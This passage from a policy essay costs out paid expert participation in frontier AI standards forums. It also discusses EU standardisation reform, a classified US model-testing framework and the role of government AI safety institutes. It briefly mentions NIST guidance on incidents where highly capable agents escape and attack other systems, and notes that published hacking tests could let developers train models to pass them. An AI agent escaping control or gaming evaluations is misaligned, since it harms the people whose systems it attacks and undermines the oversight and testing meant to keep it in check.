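According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to divide participants into two groups. A "community of interest" will exchange lessons about incidents and suggest priorities. Task Group 8 of the NIST AI Consortium will bring together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. The task group will probably have better information about how agents escape, but companies whose systems an escaped agent might attack seem to belong only in the community of interest. NIST has set no deadlines for the resulting guidance.

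### What a seat would cost

The budget below estimates what a charity in Washington would spend to employ one full-time expert to take part in a frontier AI forum. The salary is the 2025 starting salary in Washington for a federal employee at grade GS-14, a senior specialist level. The overhead is the flat rate that US federal grants allow organisations without a negotiated rate. The other amounts are assumptions.

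| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Salary | $142,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes, at 30% | $43,000 |
| Six meetings, at $2,500 each | $15,000 |
| A second specialist for a quarter of the time | $46,000 |
| Overhead, at 15% of the items above | $37,000 |
| Total | $283,000 |

The seat would cost about $850,000 over three years, and twenty such seats about $17 million. The seat includes a second specialist because one person is unlikely to understand biological weapons tests, computer security and standards law equally well.

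As a rough check, twenty grants the size of ETUC's would cost about €22 million over three years. That is probably too high for a single forum, since ETUC's grant covers many subjects. At the low end, filling all twenty seats with half-time experts, without a second specialist, would cost about $7.4 million. These figures would double if the forum took six years.

Seventeen million dollars is a lot for a charity, but a frontier developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI development spends that much in about six days. For a government, twenty seats would cost about $5.7 million a year, a little over half of what Congress allowed for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Money is therefore not a serious obstacle if a government or foundation wants broader participation.

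Choosing the twenty experts is harder. If the forum's host picks them, it can favour agreeable people. Experts paid directly by the developers may worry about losing the money if they object. A fixed three-year grant from an independent funder would at least protect them during the drafting.

### What else the money could buy

Paying for seats gives more people a chance to object, but it doesn't change who writes the first draft. A forum could instead pay for a secretariat with its own drafters. Five full-time drafters at the same rate would cost about $4.2 million over three years, a quarter of the cost of twenty seats. If the estimate that at most five people write a standard is roughly right, five drafters could have more influence on the text than twenty additional participants.

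Neutral drafters would still need critics to tell them what they had missed. They could also become too powerful, particularly if the members were too busy to check their work. A sensible forum would probably pay for a small drafting team and a few well-prepared critics before paying for all twenty seats.

Paying for testing research is the only option that would help settle the science. A consumer representative can insist on a limit for dangerous capabilities but can't supply a method for measuring them. Testing research could easily cost more than the rest of the forum, but a new test is useful even if the committee never agrees on a standard.

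Free access to a finished standard helps people who have to follow it or want to criticise it. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed making about 3,650 harmonised standards free to read, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. The proposal would also require national bodies to make it cheaper for small firms to take part, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The Commission hopes the whole reform will cut the average drafting time to four years and save companies €300 million a year. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

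Free access to a published standard comes too late for readers to influence that version. It could even make participation harder, because standards bodies often fund their work by selling the text. If they raised membership fees to replace that income, small firms would save money on reading standards but pay more to help write them. To prevent this, public money would have to replace the lost sales income.

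The organisations asking for money mostly want it to support participation in standard-setting. At a March 2026 hearing summarised in EESC (2026), a representative of the small-business association SMEunited asked for dedicated funding in the EU's long-term budget. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, wants funding for small firms and tax incentives for companies that take part. A tax incentive would mainly reward firms that already take part, so it is a poor way to improve the balance of participants.

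ECOS (2025) also asks for stable funding, and for alternatives to ordinary voting that would offset civil society's limited representation. Such alternatives matter because extra seats without votes may not change the result. One possibility is to require the committee to publish a written explanation whenever it rejects a funded body's objection.

In *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation*, the consumer organisation ANEC warns that fast-tracking standards can weaken participation and consensus. Many of JTC 21's experts were new to writing standards, according to slides from the Council of the European Union. Training new experts before drafting starts would cost little and might prevent some of the delay.

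### The federal test that outsiders can't read

The White House used a very different process for its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, which it announced on 3 August 2026 had been finalised. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House didn't disclose the document or the metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework.

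The framework seems to follow from Executive Order 14409, issued in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order created a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

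Classified tests avoid most of the drawbacks of open participation, and a few agencies can change them quickly. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because publishing hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them.

The drawback is that hardly anyone can find a mistake. The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

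Using these centres would involve independent experts while keeping the tests secret, but it wouldn't involve the public. The government could go further by publishing what the threshold means, who applies it and how a developer can appeal, while keeping the tasks classified. Driving tests work similarly, in that candidates can find out what they must be able to do but not the route.

Because the framework is secret, it can't serve as a consensus standard. A state legislature can't cite it, and an auditor without clearance can't check a company against it.

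### Government institutes as participants

Government AI safety institutes could bring public money and staff who have tested frontier models into a standards forum. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives three reasons they suit this work: they have technical experts inside government, they already cooperate internationally, and they can bring together domestic companies and researchers. Unlike ISO and IEC, they also don't need to sell standards to survive.

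The paper compares three groups of countries. "Responsiveness" means how quickly a group could write and revise standards, and "legitimacy" means how widely people would accept them.

| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | A standard that would suit the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, including the US, Britain, the EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
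| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

These ratings are judgments, but they show that the group that could agree fastest on a threshold would leave out most of the world, including China. A threshold set by the signatories could still matter a great deal, because it would cover the largest American developers.

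The paper treats the three groups as complementary. The signatories could write a threshold quickly while a wider group worked on methods and the institutes passed information between them. This division is sensible, but it depends on governments wanting common standards. The United States nominally belongs to the fastest group, but its government did not sign the Paris call in November 2026.

An institute is also an imperfect substitute for a consumer group or union. Its staff work for a government that may be promoting its AI industry or buying models for its army, and they may need the developers' goodwill to get early access to models. An institute could probably contribute most by running the draft tests and publishing how well they work, which few charities could afford to do.

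### Whether paid participation has changed an outcome

The best argument for paid participation comes from JTC 21's quality management standard. An expert active on both the European and international committees said that American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001. Other experts objected that it covers organisations rather than products, and that its definition of risk would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits.

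The participants eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. The result was EN 18286, a separate European standard from the working group that the publicly funded small-business body leads.

The Commission, which has to approve the standard, also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't meet the Act's requirements, and several of its officials were following the committee's work. The funded organisations may have helped to win the argument, but the companies would probably have lost it even without the grants.

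Civil society representatives told the Observatory that they were improving protections for fundamental rights in the working groups. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for BEUC, was more cautious, saying that participation was higher than usual in AI standards but that its effect would become clear only after the votes. StandICT.eu's impact report, *Following the Fellows*, can't settle the matter because it comes from the funding programme and the experts it paid.

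A better test would track individual objections. Researchers could compare the first draft of a standard with the final text, list the changes requested by funded experts and by companies, and count how many the committee accepted from each group. At JTC 21, they would need access to unpublished minutes and working drafts. A new forum could publish these from the start, and a funder could make that a condition of its grant.

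Better representation also has limits. The consumer advocates in the American privacy talks had seats but left because the companies wouldn't accept a basic rule on consent. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that technical standards can answer the legal and political questions that the AI Act leaves open. Developers could still refuse to lower a proposed risk limit even if twenty well-paid experts explained clearly why it was too high.
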